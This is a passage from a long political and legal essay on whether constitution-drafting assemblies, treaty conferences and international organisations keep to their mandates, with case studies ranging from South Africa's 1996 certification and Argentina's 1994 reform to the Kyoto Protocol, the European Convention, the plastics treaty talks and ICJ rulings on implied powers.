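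The bases could do nothing about this. They did keep the Council's text within terms most parties had accepted, either because the majority respected those terms or because it mostly agreed with them. But the parties had negotiated the terms to prevent a repeat of the 2022 draft, and a text that avoided everything they feared could still give voters no reason to want it. A rule that gave the losing side a veto might have worked better, since the experts, who needed each other's votes, adopted many of their articles unanimously. It might also have produced no draft. Bagni's *I falliti momenti costituenti in Cile* places the two defeats in a line of failed attempts that goes back to Salvador Allende, whom Pinochet overthrew in 1973 and whose constitutional project never reached parliament.

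## Which assemblies kept to their limits, and what held them?

Chile's twelve bases mostly required what the majority on its 2023 Council already wanted, so they were a weak test of whether fixed principles can bind reluctant drafters. South Africa was a stronger test. In 1996 its Constitutional Court compared a finished constitution with principles the parties had settled before the election, and refused to let it take effect until the elected assembly had changed it. Argentina in 1994 and France in 1958 also produced constitutions largely within their mandates, but their drafters had other reasons to comply.

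### South Africa's bargain

South Africa's white minority government announced in February 1990 that it would negotiate with the liberation movements. The talks almost failed over who should write the new constitution. The African National Congress (ANC), the largest of the movements, held that only elected representatives could do it, because none of the negotiators had a mandate from the voters. The governing National Party knew it would lose an election in which everyone could vote. It was prepared to give up power, but it wanted a say in the rules it would live under afterwards.

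In November 1993 South Africa's negotiators agreed to make the constitution in two stages. An interim constitution would apply from the election of April 1994. The two houses of the new parliament, sitting together as the Constitutional Assembly, would then have two years to pass a final text by a two-thirds majority. That text had to comply with 34 Constitutional Principles in a schedule to the interim constitution, and it would have no force until a new Constitutional Court certified that all its provisions complied. The interim constitution's preamble called the principles "a solemn pact". This is the clearest example of the two-stage method that Arato recommends.

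The government could get these terms only before the election. While it still controlled the army, the police and the budget, the ANC had good reason to make concessions for a peaceful handover. After the election, that reason would be much weaker.

Almost any democrat would have asked for some of the principles, such as a supreme constitution, independent courts and regular elections. Others look like assurances to particular groups. Every public servant was to have a fair pension, which mattered to the people who had staffed the old state. The constitution had to recognise traditional leaders and protect collective bargaining by employers as well as workers. The coalition government set up by the interim constitution had to continue until 30 April 1999. In March 1994, weeks before the vote, the negotiators added a promise that the provinces' powers would not be "substantially less than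 or substantially inferior to" those in the interim constitution. They did this partly to win over parties boycotting the process, including the Inkatha Freedom Party, which was strongest in KwaZulu-Natal.

Members of South Africa's assembly were also members of parliament, as in Nepal, where they repeatedly extended their own deadline. But South Africa's interim constitution forbade any amendment of the principles or the certification requirement. The ANC held 312 of the assembly's 490 seats, 15 short of two thirds. If the assembly deadlocked, a text backed by a simple majority could go to a referendum, where it needed 60 percent. The ANC had won more than 62 percent of the vote in 1994, so it had a fair chance of winning a referendum alone. The court had to certify that text too, so certification was the one condition the ANC could not hope to meet by votes.

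### The first judgment

The assembly passed its text on 8 May 1996, at the very end of its two years, with about 86 percent of its members in favour. Its chairperson, Cyril Ramaphosa, sent the text to the court with his certificate that it complied. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *The Constitutional Court's first ruling*, the hearing in July involved at least 47 advocates for 29 parties, organisations and individuals, and was probably the largest in the country's legal history.

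Many objectors simply disliked the text. The judges replied that they had "a judicial and not a political mandate" and could not consider whether a provision was wise. They read the 34 principles together, as broad guidelines that the assembly could satisfy in different ways. If a clause had two reasonable meanings and only one fitted the principles, they chose that one. They told later courts to depart from it only for the most compelling reasons.

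Even on this generous reading, the judges unanimously refused on 6 September to certify the text. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996) lists eight groups of failures.

| What failed in the May text | Principle | What the assembly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual employers had no right to bargain collectively | XXVIII: collective bargaining | Added the right |
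| Two statutes, on labour relations and on the truth commission, were exempt from constitutional review | IV and VII: a supreme constitution that courts enforce | Dropped both exemptions |
| Amendments needed a larger majority but no special procedure | XV: special procedures and special majorities | Required a separate bill and 30 days' public notice |
| The Bill of Rights was as easy to amend as most other provisions | II: entrenched rights | Added the consent of six of the nine provinces |
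| A simple majority could remove the Auditor-General and the Public Protector, an ombudsman | XXIX: independent watchdogs | Required two thirds |
| The Public Service Commission had no stated powers | XX and XXIX: provincial autonomy, independence | Listed its powers |
| Local government had no framework, law-making procedure or suitable taxing powers | X, XXIV and XXV | Defined three categories of municipality, with procedures and taxing powers |
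| The provinces had substantially less power than before | XVIII.2 | Made it harder for national law to override provincial law and returned some control over the police |

The assembly's text failed mostly where a principle's wording was specific. Principle XXVIII protected the right of "employers" to bargain, but the assembly had protected only employers' organisations. Principle XV required special procedures as well as special majorities, so a larger majority alone was not enough. The judges also read "entrenched" to mean that the Bill of Rights needed more protection than the constitution's ordinary provisions.

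Looser wording left the assembly much more room. Principle II required "all universally accepted fundamental rights", and the judges looked for wide agreement among treaties and foreign constitutions. Landowners and business groups argued that the state should pay market value when it took property. The judges accepted the assembly's version because democracies protected property in many different ways, and some did not mention it in their constitutions at all. They also rejected employers' claim to a right to lock out workers, which only a handful of constitutions recognised. Principle II set a fairly low minimum, and the assembly could still add rights that were not universal, such as access to housing and health care.

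The judges called the promise to the provinces the hardest question. They compared provincial powers in the interim and May texts one by one. The assembly had reduced the provinces' role in policing, tertiary education, local government and traditional leadership, but the judges did not think these cuts were substantial by themselves. The deciding factor was a new rule on conflicts between national and provincial laws. It let national standards prevail when "the interests of the country as a whole" required them, and it presumed some national laws to be necessary once the second chamber of parliament had passed them.

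### The second judgment

The interim constitution gave the assembly three months to amend the text, and the assembly did so in five weeks. Three days after the ruling, the lawyers Cheadle and Haysom (1996), in *Constitutional Court Decision on Certification*, were going through the defects one by one to find remedies. The assembly passed the new version on 11 October. The judges later remarked that the assembly seemed to have used their first judgment as "the blueprint". It even revised the list of rights that the state may not suspend in an emergency, which the judges had criticised but not treated as a ground for refusing certification.

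The National Party had objected in July but did not oppose certification this time. Inkatha, the small Democratic Party, the province of KwaZulu-Natal, and eighteen individuals and groups opposed it. They could reopen points the court had already decided, but the judges warned that anyone who tried had "a formidable task".

The assembly made only narrow changes to provincial powers, leaving three of the four cuts as they were. Provinces gained a say in choosing their police commissioners and could start proceedings to remove one they no longer trusted, but they did not regain the control over policing they had under the interim constitution. National law would now prevail for the sake of uniformity only on matters that required uniformity to be dealt with effectively, and the presumption in favour of national law was gone. On 4 December the Constitutional Court of South Africa certified the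 text, concluding that the provinces still had less power than before, "but not substantially so".

"Substantially" has no exact threshold, and the judges had admitted in September that their answer was partly subjective. But they had an existing text to compare against, which most of the principles did not provide. The requirement of a "framework" for local government structures had no such benchmark. KwaZulu-Natal argued that the amended text still did not say what types of municipality a province could create. The judges answered that the words were "vague and imprecise" and that a framework could leave such details to legislation.

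### How much the principles changed

The court's refusal shows that the principles constrained the text, since the assembly had passed the May version by a huge majority and then had to change it. The principles may also have kept other provisions out of the May version, because the drafters knew the court would review it, but that influence is impossible to measure.

The ANC lost little through the visible changes. It governed seven of the nine provinces in 1996, so it could already obtain the six provincial votes needed to amend the Bill of Rights. Most of the principles also described a state that the ANC already wanted. The National Party had hoped for a lasting share of power, but the principles guaranteed one only until 1999. The final constitution gave it no share after that, and the day after the May vote the party announced that it would leave the government.

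The principles also applied only once. After certification, no court could reconsider whether the text complied with them, and the constitution's own rules governed later amendments. Two thirds of the National Assembly and six provinces can now together take away powers that the 1993 bargain protected.

The court enforced the limits, but it needed the assembly's cooperation. When it refused the text, it sent it back with reasons and a list of defects that the judges thought should be easy to fix. Obeying took five weeks and required some secondary concessions from the ANC, whereas defying the court would have meant governing under a constitution with no legal force and breaking a pact that had helped to prevent a civil war. The court's authority would have faced a much harder test if a principle had forbidden something the ANC thought essential.

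### Namibia had no certifying court

Namibia's constituent assembly kept to a similar set of principles without a court to enforce them. Five Western governments drew up the principles in 1982 during negotiations over independence from South Africa, which had ruled Namibia since the First World War, and the parties accepted them. They required, among other things, a bill of rights, independent courts and a two-thirds vote for the constitution. In the UN-supervised election of November 1989, the liberation movement SWAPO won 41 of the assembly's 72 seats, seven short of two thirds.

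Namibia's assembly unanimously adopted the 1982 principles as its framework at its first meeting and unanimously passed a constitution less than three months later, in February 1990. SWAPO needed votes from other parties, and every party wanted independence without delay. These two conditions seem to have been enough to keep the assembly to the principles. Namibia's experience suggests that South Africa's assembly might have followed much of its own mandate without a court, though probably not the promise to the provinces, which the May text had already broken.

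### Argentina's package

In Argentina, two parties settled most of the reform's content before voters elected the convention that would write it. President Carlos Menem, a Peronist, wanted a second term, but the constitution barred consecutive terms. To change it, two thirds of Congress had to declare a reform necessary, and an elected convention then had to carry it out. The Peronists could not reach two thirds without the Radical party, so Menem called an advisory referendum to put pressure on the Radicals. On 14 November 1993, he and their leader, former president Raúl Alfonsín, signed the Pact of Olivos, which allowed Menem to seek re-election in return for limits on the presidency.

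In December, Congress wrote the bargain into law as *Ley Nº24.309* (Congreso de la Nación Argentina, 1993). The law listed the articles that the convention could change and divided the reforms into two groups. The first, the "basic core", had thirteen points, some in nearly final wording. For example, a presidential candidate would win in the first round with more than 45 percent of the vote, or with at least 40 percent and a lead of more than ten points. The convention had to accept or reject the whole core in a single vote. The delegates could freely debate the second group, which had sixteen subjects, including the environment and the rank of treaties.

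Other articles of the law protected these terms. Any change outside the listed powers would be "null, of absolute nullity". The delegates could not amend the existing chapter on rights, and they had ninety days to finish, with no extension.

The single vote kept either party from approving its own half of the bargain and rejecting the other. Without it, the Peronists might have found allies for re-election among the smaller parties and then rejected the limits on the president. The rule left delegates little to decide, which was also the Tennessee judges' objection to a detailed call. A delegate challenged the rule in Argentina too, but the Supreme Court held the case moot because the convention had already written the single vote into its rules of procedure.

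The two parties won more than 200 of the convention's 305 seats in April 1994, and the Peronists alone had fewer than half. The delegates approved the core intact and finished in August, within the ninety days. Menem won his second term the following year. During the convention, each party kept to the limits because it feared that dropping a concession would put at risk what it had received in exchange.

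The delegates took more liberty with the second group. Congress had allowed a new chapter of four articles on rights and democracy, and they wrote eight, though all on listed subjects. They left the old rights chapter alone, but they used their power over the rank of treaties to give a series of human rights agreements constitutional status. They added that these agreements repealed nothing in the constitution's first part, which contains that chapter. This respected the wording of the ban on changing the old chapter while greatly enlarging the rights that courts could enforce.

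### Fayt, Schiffrin and the judges' retirement age

The main test of the nullity clause was a rule about elderly judges. Federal judges had held office for as long as they behaved well, but the convention required them to get a new, renewable five-year appointment from the president and the Senate at 75. The rule was to take effect in August 1999. Carlos Fayt, a Supreme Court judge who was already over 75, sued to have it declared void.

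On 19 August 1999, five days before the rule would have applied, his colleagues ruled for him by six votes to one. They held that courts could review whether a convention had stayed within the powers Congress gave it. Article 96 of the old constitution, which protected judges' tenure, was not on the list of articles Congress had opened to change. Congress had opened the article on how the president appoints judges, but the majority held that a power to change appointments did not include a power to end a sitting judge's tenure. They declared the rule void under the 1993 law.

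The ruling has good support in the text of the law, which said that the basic core defined the purpose and scope of the changes to the listed articles. The core's point on appointing judges did not mention age. The argument against the ruling is that the open subjects included "updating" the powers of Congress and the president. A rule that a judge must be appointed again at 75 does change the president's powers, and the convention had put it in the article that lists them. The ruling is also weaker because the Supreme Court's members were deciding how long Supreme Court judges could stay in office. Fayt stayed on the court until 2015, when he was 97.

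On 28 March 2017 a court with none of the same members overruled the Fayt decision. Leopoldo Schiffrin, a federal appeal judge, had asked for the same protection as Fayt, and he lost by three votes to one. The majority accepted that courts could review a convention's work but said they should defer to an elected body that speaks for the people. A court should annul a reform only if it plainly and seriously conflicts with the powers Congress gave, or if it damages the republican system or the essence of fundamental rights. The majority held that the convention had authority over the appointment of judges and could reasonably think this included an age limit. It also held that the limit did not destroy judicial independence, since life tenure is only one way to protect it. Judge Carlos Rosenkrantz dissented, arguing that Congress had to authorise a change to tenure expressly and had not done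 so.

The 2017 standard is probably sounder, because a strict reading of the list would also have threatened the four extra articles on rights, which nobody wanted to lose. But the 2017 standard leaves the nullity clause with little effect except in extreme cases, and a future Congress that writes a closed list now has less reason to expect a court to enforce it strictly. Chicata Campos (2019), in *La Ley 24.309 de Necesidad de Reforma Constitucional*, notes that the rulings, made by differently composed courts, still cause dispute.

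Argentina's court, unlike South Africa's and Colombia's, ruled on the convention's limits after the constitution was in force. By then the court could only remove a clause, and the convention no longer existed to write a better one.

### France, 1958

A mandate may also succeed because the drafter wants nothing it forbids. In May 1958 a revolt by settlers and army officers in Algeria brought France close to civil war, and parliament turned to General Charles de Gaulle. He became prime minister on 1 June and asked for authority to write a new constitution. Parliament had given Marshal Pétain that power in July 1940 with almost no conditions, and this time it was more careful.

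France's law of 3 June 1958 set five conditions for the new constitution. Universal suffrage had to be the only source of power, the executive and the legislature had to be separate, and the government had to answer to parliament. The courts had to be independent, and the constitution had to provide for relations with France's overseas peoples. De Gaulle also had to consult a committee in which members of parliament held two thirds of the seats, take advice from the Council of State and hold a referendum.

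De Gaulle met all of the conditions, which were valid, and in September 1958 about 79 percent of voters in mainland France approved the constitution. But the conditions had little effect on the text, because he had already set out its main ideas in a speech at Bayeux in 1946. The condition most likely to restrict him was that the government had to answer to parliament. This ruled out an American-style presidency, which he did not want.

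In 1962, de Gaulle bypassed a constitutional rule that stood in his way. He wanted voters to elect the president directly, but the new constitution required both houses of parliament to approve an amendment first. Expecting them to refuse, he used another article, which let the president put certain bills straight to a referendum. About 62 percent voted yes, and the Constitutional Council held that it had no power to review a law that the people had adopted. His compliance in 1958 is therefore weak evidence that parliament's conditions would have held him if he had wanted something they ruled out.

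## Do treaty conferences keep to the mandates that convene them?

Governments that call a treaty conference often agree with its mandate from the start, as de Gaulle did with parliament's conditions, because they negotiate the mandate themselves and then send delegates to carry it out. Those who convene the conference and those who write the treaty, Elster's "kingmaker" and "king", are largely the same people.

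Members of a constituent assembly are usually free to vote as they like once seated, but a diplomat at a treaty conference carries instructions from a government that can replace him or refuse to sign what he negotiated. By default, international law lets a conference adopt a treaty text by two thirds of the states present and voting, but many conferences work by consensus, so a text passes only if no delegation formally objects. Even after adoption, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, whereas a new constitution also binds citizens who voted against it in a referendum.

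Treaty conferences should exceed their mandates less often than constitutional assemblies do, because under consensus any state that likes the mandate can block a departure from it. But any state can also block a draft that stays within the mandate. If each of 183 states, the number at the 2025 plastics talks in Geneva, independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99 to the power of 183, or about 16 percent. If two thirds were enough, the draft would be almost certain to pass. Governments act in blocs, so the real odds are better, but weakened drafts and deadlock should still be common when everyone must consent.

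### San Francisco, 1945

The mandate for the conference that wrote the United Nations Charter came from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Their officials had drafted proposals at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944, but could not agree on how the Security Council would vote. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled that at Yalta in February 1945. Substantive decisions would need seven of the Council's eleven votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gave each of the five permanent members a veto. A permanent member involved in a dispute would have to abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but could still veto sanctions or force.

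The invitations suggested that the conference treat these proposals as "affording a basis" for a charter. The fifty delegations could change any part of them by a two-thirds vote, and many wanted to change the veto. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, accepted a veto over the use of force but not over conciliation. The smaller states sent the sponsors 23 questions about how the veto would work. The sponsors replied on 7 June that the veto had to cover even early steps, such as an investigation, because these could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. They conceded only that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation ripped up a copy of the draft as he told the smaller states that if they defeated the veto, they would have to report at home that they had also torn up the Charter.

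Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The Yalta formula then passed in committee by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions. If the abstainers had voted no, the formula would have had 30 of 47 votes, or 64 percent, just short of the two thirds it needed. The smaller states therefore had enough votes to defeat it but chose not to. The United States had stayed out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and few governments wanted that to happen again.

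The formula went into the Charter almost word for word. The smaller states won changes elsewhere, including a wider right of discussion for the General Assembly, an express right of self-defence and a provision for a later conference to review the Charter. No such conference has met. All five permanent members would have to ratify any amendment it proposed, so any one of them could block a change to the veto. The US Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

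The sponsors' mandate held because they could enforce it by staying away. The mandate also did not drive away any member the organisation needed, because the states it needed most had written the terms.

### Berlin and Kyoto

Climate negotiators gave themselves a much stricter mandate fifty years later. Under the 1992 climate convention, industrialised countries had agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels, but without binding targets. The convention's members met in Berlin in spring 1995 to decide what should follow. ecbi's *Process and Substance*, a memoir by Sweden's chief negotiator, who chaired the working group on the question, recalls meetings almost every day of the conference and a decision in the early hours of 7 April.

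The Berlin Mandate called for a protocol or other legal instrument by 1997, with numerical limits on the emissions of the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the convention. The negotiations were to "not introduce any new commitments for Parties not included in Annex I", meaning the developing countries. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, those countries had refused binding cuts, arguing that rich countries bore the historical responsibility, that their own priority was to end poverty and that they had less money to pay for reductions. The mandate did not set the size of the cuts. Governments agreed only to consider a proposal by small island states for industrialised countries to cut emissions by 20 percent by 2005, according to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996).

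The American government had accepted these terms, but a treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the US Senate. Fourteen months before the final conference, Morrissey (1996) noted in *Global Climate Change*, a report for Congress, that many people thought the mandate was flawed because it kept different commitments for rich and poor countries, and that members of Congress feared a competitive disadvantage. In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign any protocol that limited its emissions unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy.

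The delegates at Kyoto kept to their mandate. The protocol they adopted in December 1997 committed the industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–12, and it repeated almost exactly the Berlin wording that ruled out new commitments for developing countries. A draft article would have departed from the mandate by letting developing countries take on voluntary targets, but the chairman dropped it on the last night because China, India and other states that benefited from the mandate opposed it.

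President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for 55 percent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for about 17, so without them the remaining countries could reach only 47 percent. Russia could therefore demand concessions for ratifying, and it waited until late 2004. The protocol came into force in February 2005, almost ten years after Berlin. *Berlin Mandate*, an encyclopedia entry, treats this delay as bearing out the critics who had wanted immediate action.

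The mandate gave American opponents of the protocol their best argument, but a protocol that bound China and India might have failed in the Senate too. The Senate had a second condition, about economic harm, and American business groups were lobbying against any targets. China and India would probably also have refused to join such a protocol. When governments began again in 2011, they called for an agreement "applicable to all Parties". This led to the Paris Agreement of 2015, which has weaker obligations and lets each country set its own target. President Obama joined it without asking the Senate. Although the new mandate covered everyone, the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

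### The European Convention, 2002–03

Most members of the European Union's convention had no instructions from governments, so it offers a test of the role such instructions play. In December 2001 the EU's leaders met at Laeken, in Brussels, and issued a declaration with some sixty questions about the Union's future. They asked a convention to consider the questions and report within about a year, either with options or, if its members reached consensus, with recommendations. The report would be a "starting point" for a conference of governments, which would make the decisions. The leaders mentioned a constitution only to ask whether simplifying the treaties might lead to one "in the long run".

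The Convention had 105 members, including 72 national or European parliamentarians and 28 representatives of the governments of member and candidate states. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the former French president who chaired it, decided at the start to aim for a single text instead of a list of options. He held no votes on the text and declared consensus when he judged that the members had reached it. In July 2003 he delivered a complete draft constitution.

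| What the leaders asked at Laeken | The Convention's draft, 2003 | The Lisbon Treaty, in force 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| How to make the division of powers clearer | Exclusive, shared and supporting powers | Kept |
| Whether to include the Charter of Fundamental Rights | The full text, as Part II | Binding, but outside the treaties |
| Whether to keep the six-month rotating presidency | A longer-term president of the European Council | Kept |
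| How to coordinate foreign policy | A Union minister for foreign affairs | The same post, called High Representative |
| Whether national parliaments should check EU proposals | A third of them could force a review | Kept and strengthened |
| Whether simpler treaties might one day lead to a constitution | One constitution replacing the existing treaties | Two amended treaties and no constitution |

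The Convention kept to its mandate, since it answered the leaders' questions and they had invited recommendations. But it finished a draft constitution in seventeen months, when a constitution had been only a remote possibility, and this went well beyond what several governments had expected. A few Eurosceptic members complained in a minority report that the leaders at Laeken had asked for a Union closer to its citizens and that the draft would move it further away.

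The governments then reasserted control over the text. Their talks collapsed in December 2003 because Spain and Poland wanted to keep the generous voting weights they had under the existing treaty. They reached agreement in June 2004 after raising the thresholds for a majority vote in the Council, where ministers vote on laws, from 50 percent of states and 60 percent of the population to 55 and 65 percent. The substance of the draft otherwise survived largely intact.

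Unlike the Philadelphia delegates, the drafters of the European constitution kept the existing ratification rule, so all 25 member states had to ratify the text. About 55 percent of French voters rejected it on 29 May 2005, and about 62 percent of Dutch voters rejected it three days later. Polls for the European Commission found that French opponents worried most about jobs, while Dutch opponents most often said they had too little information. Neither group was mainly judging whether the Convention had kept to its mandate.

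In June 2007 the leaders issued a different kind of mandate. In it they set out most of the new treaty's content in detail, declared that they had abandoned the idea of a constitution, and made the mandate the "exclusive basis and framework" for the next conference. The delegates finished in three months, with small concessions to Poland and Italy, and the governments signed the treaty at Lisbon in December. This time the French and Dutch parliaments ratified it without a referendum. Irish voters rejected it in 2008 and accepted it in 2009, after the other governments promised, among other things, that every country would keep its own commissioner.

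The detailed mandate of 2007 worked because the leaders had already done the bargaining when they wrote it. That made it easy to obey, as Argentina's pact was for its two parties. The Laeken mandate left the bargaining to a body whose members mostly took no orders from governments, and that body went further than the governments would have gone alone. Both results fit the prediction, although it leaves out the voters, who did the most damage.

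### The full life cycle of plastic

The mandate for the plastics treaty is specific about the treaty's form but vague about its most contentious subject. In March 2022 the United Nations Environment Assembly, where all UN members meet on environmental policy, adopted resolution 5/14, which set up an intergovernmental committee to write a binding treaty on plastic pollution using "a comprehensive approach that addresses the full life cycle of plastic". The committee was to promote sustainable production and consumption through measures including product design and waste management. It had the "ambition" of finishing by the end of 2024.

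It is disputed whether the resolution allows the committee to limit plastic production. Supporters of limits cite the International Organization for Standardization's definition of a life cycle, which runs from "raw material acquisition" to "final disposal". Opponents answer that the resolution's subject is pollution, and that a factory does not pollute by making plastic pellets for later use. Down To Earth's *Global Plastic Profiles 2025* (2025) lists Iran, Kazakhstan and Russia among the states that asked to exclude hydrocarbons and polymers, while the African Group wanted the entire life cycle covered. According to Down To Earth, Russia also held that emissions from virgin (newly made) polymers fell outside the resolution. In August 2025 Kuwait (2025) proposed a treaty centred on the collection, transport and disposal of waste.

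The wording favours the supporters in that a full life cycle includes production, and "among other things" leaves the list of methods open. A treaty with production limits would therefore be within the mandate, but nothing in the resolution requires a cap, so a treaty without limits probably would be too. Some of the opponents seem to accept that their reading is not the natural one. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025), a record of the Geneva session, describes delegates admitting in informal talks that their definition of the life cycle was legal and political, not scientific.

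States kept the mandate vague so that they could agree on it. A bracketed draft from the 2022 session, in the records of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, shows that they were still disputing whether the treaty should cover all plastic pollution or only the marine kind. A resolution that decided the question of production might never have passed. The argument resumed when states had to write the treaty.

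The committee was supposed to finish the treaty in Busan, South Korea, at the end of 2024. Delegates instead argued over whether the resolution covered production, plastic products and chemicals of concern, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25 November* (2024). Talks resumed in Geneva in August 2025. On 13 August, with two days left, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, circulated a draft that left out sustainable production, and dozens of delegations protested. He issued a revised text early on the last day. In the closing session, Uganda's delegate complained that the revision had "veered off the mandate", while Uruguay's found it "in line with the mandate". The meeting ended with four versions of the treaty in circulation and no agreement on which to use next.

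The committee's voting rules made this worse. Its draft rules of procedure allow a vote when consensus fails, but delegates never agreed to that provision, so it remains in brackets while they apply the rest. Any state that objects can therefore hold out for its own reading of the resolution. Laeken's mandate was just as open, but the members of the European Convention could settle on their own answers because governments would make the final decision later. In the plastics committee, governments negotiate the text themselves.

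States can also try to change the mandate. Indonesia called for a new one at Geneva, and other delegates worried that it would shrink the treaty to waste management. IPEN's *Defending the Integrity of the Plastics Treaty Negotiations* (2025), a brief from a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, argues that the Environment Assembly has no legal power to alter the mandate, because the committee is an independent negotiation among states and not a subsidiary body of the assembly. The 2022 draft gives this some support, since it had a phrase in brackets placing the committee "under the auspices" of the assembly, which the final resolution omits. But the same states sit in the assembly and the committee, and the brief notes that the mandate for the earlier mercury treaty allowed the assembly's predecessor to supplement it. A legal argument about subsidiary bodies would be unlikely to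 stop governments that agreed on a new mandate, but they have not agreed on one. After an organisational session in February 2026, the new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, promised in a letter published by the committee (INC on Plastic Pollution, 2026) to deliver a treaty under resolution 5/14.

Cordano has since tried to settle the interpretation in the treaty itself. In August 2026 he published an "aid to negotiations", an informal text with options for each article. Critics quoted by Renewable Matter thought it did not adequately reflect the mandate. Heads of delegation discussed it in Bangkok at the end of September. A revised version includes an article on scope, quoted in Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, under which the treaty would not apply to "hydrocarbons and their derivatives", nor to "[levels of] production" of plastic polymers in primary forms. The brackets mark a choice between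 excluding production entirely and excluding only caps on its volume. Kuwait's 2025 proposal had used the same phrase about hydrocarbons.

Both sides still argue from the mandate. Ocean Conservancy's plastics director complains that the draft ignores the treaty's original mandate "to end plastic pollution". The president of an American plastics trade group uses the same words to argue against rules on chemicals, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Cordano told reporters in early December 2026 that the differences were solvable. In October he had thought a deal was possible at the next full session, in Nairobi in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Delegates can still accept, change or strike out any part of his text.

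IPEN wants the committee to vote when consensus fails. About 100 countries favour action on production, and with some others they might reach two thirds. A vote would end the dispute over the resolution's meaning, but it could not make the United States or Saudi Arabia, which oppose any limit on production, ratify the result. China, which makes roughly a third of the world's plastic, has also been wary. Kyoto shows the risk of a major emitter staying outside a treaty. But the European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste.

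Negotiations could also move outside the committee. EIA (2026), an environmental campaign group, sets out other routes to a binding agreement in case a few states keep blocking this one, and IPEN describes a treaty among willing countries that others could join later. Canada led such a process on landmines after talks in the UN's disarmament conference stalled. That process produced the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, within about a year, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

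## Do international organisations keep to the purposes written at their founding?

After delegates finish a treaty, other diplomats and officials spend decades applying it to situations the drafters never considered. They can take an organisation far from its original aims without amending the treaty, and mandate drift usually happens this way. The powers the treaty gave the organisation determine whether the drift is lawful, but stopping it depends on who is able to object.

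### Express and implied powers

Unlike states, which can generally do whatever international law does not forbid, an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it, a rule called the principle of speciality. It may also have implied powers, which the treaty does not mention but which the organisation needs to do its job. Anything further is *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained these ideas in three advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from UN bodies and carry authority but are not binding.

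In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an attack, both for its own loss and for the victim's. The Charter did not cover this. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice reasoned that the UN had to send people to dangerous places, and that an agent who relied on his own government for protection would not be independent. It concluded that the members must have given the UN this power "by necessary implication". It added that an organisation's rights and duties depend on its purposes as stated or implied in its founding documents "and developed in practice", which allows an organisation's own conduct to widen its powers. Judge Green Hackworth dissented on compensation for victims,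 arguing that an implied power must derive from an express one. His test was stricter because the UN's functions, from which the majority had inferred the power, are much broader than its listed powers.

The second opinion concerned the cost of peacekeeping. The UN had sent troops to Egypt in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, and several members, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay for them. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping and leaves "action" on threats to peace to the Security Council, but the General Assembly had created the force in Egypt. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to five that members had to share the costs. The judges read "action" to mean coercion, and these troops had not gone to coerce any state. They also established a presumption that the UN acts within its powers when its action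 is appropriate for one of its stated purposes. Since those purposes include peace, friendly relations, human rights and economic cooperation, the presumption covers most things the UN is likely to do.

In the third opinion the judges found a limit. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, including the WHO's own constitution. Its member states argued that only prevention could deal with the health effects of nuclear war, and that prevention required a clear legal position. The International Court of Justice (1996) refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. The judges said the WHO could treat the victims and study the effects, but that this work would be the same whether the weapons were legal or not. If any subject that affected health fell within the WHO's powers, they reasoned, the idea of a specialised agency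 would mean very little. The WHO's members had approved the question by the required majority, but the judges held that a valid vote could not authorise an act beyond the organisation's powers. On the same day they answered a very similar question from the General Assembly, so the limit mostly affected which body could ask.

### Who can object?

At San Francisco in 1945, states rejected proposals to make the International Court of Justice the final interpreter of the UN Charter. In 1962 the Court concluded that each UN body must, at least at first, decide for itself how far its powers go. Sieyès described this problem of a body judging its own case, and members have few ways around it. Only states can be parties to a case before the Court, so nobody can sue the UN or the WHO there. A member that wants an advisory opinion has to persuade an authorised body to request one, which usually means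 winning over the majority that took the disputed decision.

The majority in an assembly sometimes asks a court to review a decision it has made. In 1959 the assembly of the UN's maritime organisation left Liberia and Panama off its safety committee, although both were among the eight largest shipping nations by registered tonnage. It then asked the International Court of Justice whether the election was lawful. The judges said in 1960 that it was not, and the assembly elected a new committee.

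Members who lose can also withhold money. The Soviet Union and France kept refusing to pay for peacekeeping after the 1962 opinion, and in 1965 the General Assembly gave up trying to suspend the votes of members in arrears. Withholding money is a crude check that works best for rich or powerful members. The European Union is unusual in having a court where a single government can sue to annul an act of the organisation.

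### The Whaling Commission's change of purpose

Fifteen governments founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946. The preamble to their treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), gives the aim as conserving whale stocks to allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". It also mentions safeguarding whales for future generations and protecting every species from over-fishing, but it treats whales throughout as a resource.

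The treaty sets catch limits in an attached schedule, which the commission can amend by three quarters of the votes cast. Amendments must be based on scientific findings and consider the industry's interests. A government is not bound by an amendment if it objects within a set period of at least 90 days.

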